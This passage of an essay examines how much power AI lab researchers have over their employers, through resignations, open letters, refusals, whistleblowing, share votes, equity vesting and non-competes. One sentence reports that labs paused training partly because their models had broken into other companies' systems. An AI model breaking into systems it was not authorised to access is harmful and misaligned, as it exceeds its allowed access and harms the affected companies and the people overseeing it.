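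OpenAI's staff probably could not have forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman so quickly without Microsoft, which itself had little leverage over the board beyond the threat that staff would leave. The crisis is therefore a poor guide to what researchers can do against management. OpenAI's employees were defending their chief executive, the largest investor was on their side, and winning protected the value of their shares. Researchers who object to a profitable release would usually have none of these advantages.

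### Leaving

Several of OpenAI's safety researchers opposed management in 2024, and most of them eventually left. Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May after the dispute over compute for their Superalignment team. In October, OpenAI disbanded a team that advised on AGI readiness when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told *Fortune* that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and only about 16 remained by August.

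These departures embarrassed OpenAI and helped its competitors. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks and led similar research there. But there is no public sign that the departures made OpenAI delay a model. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that an organisation can lose its best critics when the people who care most about quality leave first, and something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI.

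Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety team in February 2026, saying the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

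Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed parts of it while still employed there. Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Investors still readily bought Anthropic's stock when it listed two months later, so the public can learn a great deal from a resignation without the laboratory becoming harder to finance.

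Owners also kept control after Yann LeCun left Meta and all of Musk's co-founders left xAI. A threat to leave can be more effective than a resignation, because the owner can still act to keep the researcher. Shengjia Zhao became Meta's chief scientist after threatening to go back to OpenAI.

### Letters and refusals

Researchers can object by letter without giving up their jobs, but signers rarely threaten the company with immediate harm, as they did in the OpenAI letter of 2023. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. In August TIME reported that they had received no meaningful response. Google could ignore the letter with little harm to itself because nobody had threatened to stop work.

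In the largest letter so far, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), laboratory employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. Its signers included Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

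OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Nolan reports that they paused some training partly in response. This is only modest evidence of staff power, because the signers asked for something their own leaders said they wanted, and both companies were also reacting to incidents in which their models had broken into other companies' systems. About 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI, roughly 9% of its 4,500 employees, compared with 96% in 2023.

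Meta is a better test because its owner disagreed with the letter. Mark Zuckerberg published his objections on the day it appeared, although his chief scientist, Zhao, had signed it, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Zhao could state his view publicly, but signing gave him no say over Meta's policy.

OpenAI's staff did get their way over a political donation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told them in 2026 he had no plans to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry, and called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and attributes the decision to staff pressure. The concession saved Brockman $25 million and didn't require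 OpenAI to change any model, so staff could win it much more easily than a delayed release.

Refusing a particular job can work better than signing a letter when few other people can do that job. In 2018 nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which Google needed to win classified government work. Bloomberg reported that Google postponed the feature. Thousands of employees were also protesting against Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it.

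In April 2024, by contrast, Google dismissed about 50 people after staff occupied its offices to protest against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. The sit-ins disrupted other people's work, which gave Google a reason for the dismissals, and the protesters weren't withholding a skill that the contract depended on. The success of 2018 didn't last either, since Google later dropped its pledge not to work on weapons.

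### Reporting concerns

Researchers who can't stop a decision themselves may be able to inform someone with the power to stop it. Sutskever sent his memo to directors who had the power to dismiss Altman. It led to the dismissal, but the directors acted quickly and couldn't explain their decision convincingly to the staff. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

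In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism, set up anonymous reporting channels and promise not to retaliate. Six of them signed anonymously. The following month, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to do so.

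In 2025, California passed SB 53, which adopted part of what the letter asked for and took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell public authorities, or managers with the power to deal with it, about a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law doesn't give researchers the right to stop a model, or a general right to share confidential information with journalists or outside experts.

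The limits of informal permission became clear in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, but it didn't publish the details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and didn't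 link the dismissals to METR or the investigation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the committee that can stop a release. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and describe rules the company was still writing while they worked. Balesni believed senior staff supported his contacts with other laboratories. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email through access the company had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

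Outsiders can't tell whose account is right. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, the case shows that a manager's informal approval gives a researcher little protection, because the manager can later withdraw it. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals might mean that fewer warnings reach the board, including ones it would want to hear.

### Votes attached to employees' shares

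Anthropic's employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few protected matters and would give them a formal role in some disputes. The shares have existed only since the listing, and there is no public case of employees using them to block anything. OpenAI's employees own substantial stock, but only the Foundation can appoint directors.

Employees who own ordinary shares can put proposals to a shareholder vote, as they did at Amazon in 2019. Their proposal for a climate plan had the public support of more than 7,000 colleagues but failed with roughly 30% of the vote. That September, the day before a staff walkout, Amazon announced a plan to reach net-zero emissions. The vote may have helped, but so may the walkout and the general pressure on large companies that year. At Meta, a proposal that Zuckerberg opposed would fail even if every employee voted for it.

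### What ties researchers to a laboratory

Unvested shares are probably the most common reason researchers stay or keep quiet. A laboratory typically grants stock that vests over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses whatever has not vested. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Suppose a researcher has an $8 million grant that vests over four years, with the first quarter due after twelve months. Leaving after ten months would mean losing the whole grant, including $2 million due two months later.

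*The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait six months for their first equity. The change makes leaving early less expensive and also helps researchers who fear dismissal in their first months, though they still lose any equity that has not vested.

Employees of a private company usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale before they can sell even vested shares. CNBC reported in 2024 that OpenAI could exclude former employees from these sales, and had limited some of them to selling $2 million of stock while letting current staff sell up to $10 million. OpenAI then promised to treat both groups equally. Anthropic lost most of this leverage over employees when it listed, since they can sell on the stock market once any temporary restrictions end.

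In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees could also lose their vested equity if they refused to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Kokotajlo refused, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman apologised. He said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI these powers. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from their promises and said it wouldn't cancel vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The threat had probably silenced people even though OpenAI never carried it out, and it ended soon after the public learned of it.

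Ordinary confidentiality terms remained in force. They legitimately protect information such as unreleased training methods, which could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, but they also make it risky for a researcher to support a warning with evidence. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 after accusing him of leaking. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied firing him for his earlier complaints to the board about security.

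A researcher's freedom to leave for a competitor can depend as much on where they work as on their contract. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind employees in Britain had non-compete terms that barred them from working for a competitor for up to a year while Google kept paying them. English courts can enforce such terms if they go no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, but California law voids nearly all of them.

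Sutskever left OpenAI in San Francisco in May 2024 and announced a new laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, five weeks later. Under a twelve-month British non-compete, he might have had to wait until May 2025, by which time the laboratory had in fact raised $3 billion. Zhao's threat to return to OpenAI would also have been much less convincing in London.

### Does a new laboratory just mean new investors?

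A sceptic could say that researchers who leave only exchange one capital provider for another. The new laboratory needs chips and money too, and often gets them from the companies that supplied the old one. The funding of three laboratories founded by former OpenAI staff supports part of this objection.

| Laboratory | Early funding | Known terms | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022 | The largest early investor, FTX, held non-voting shares | Public listing in 2026, with seven founders directing 50.1% of the general vote |
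| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, then $2 billion at $32 billion | Voting terms undisclosed | Reportedly refused an offer from Meta, which then hired its chief executive |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation | Murati reportedly had the deciding vote on the board | Several co-founders left for Meta and OpenAI |

Alphabet and Nvidia both invested in Safe Superintelligence, which also rents Google's chips. Nvidia and AMD invested in Thinking Machines, which Murati started after leaving OpenAI. The founders still depended on large technology companies, but now they had to give up little control. If the reported valuations include the new money, investors paid $3 billion for about a quarter of Safe Superintelligence and $2 billion for about a sixth of Thinking Machines, before either company had much to sell.

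Thinking Machines' terms were especially favourable to its founder, Murati. The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on the board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. Members of the founding team held shares with 100 times the usual votes, and had let her vote them. OpenAI's board had replaced her after about two days as interim chief executive, but the board of Thinking Machines couldn't replace her without her consent.

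Sutskever's new position also mattered in practice. CNBC reported that he rejected Meta's attempt to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025. At OpenAI he had been one of six directors and had lost his seat within a week of voting against Altman. The objection is therefore too strong when applied to founders, because they can use scarce expertise to obtain formal rights when investors are competing to fund them.

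The founders' control rights don't stop their colleagues from leaving. After Sutskever refused to sell his company, Meta hired its co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines lost its co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Murati announced that the company had parted ways with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and OpenAI said the same day that it was hiring him and another co-founder, Luke Metz. John Schulman, a co-founder of both OpenAI and Thinking Machines, stayed at Thinking Machines and signed the July letter as its chief scientist. Researchers who join these laboratories later are in much the same position as researchers at OpenAI were, except that a founder holds control instead of a board.

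Limited funding also restricts the new laboratories' independence. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would last less than two months. A small laboratory can spend far less if it pursues a different method, as Sutskever intended. If that method turns out to need frontier-scale training, he will have to ask investors for more money, and the terms will depend on how many still want to fund him.
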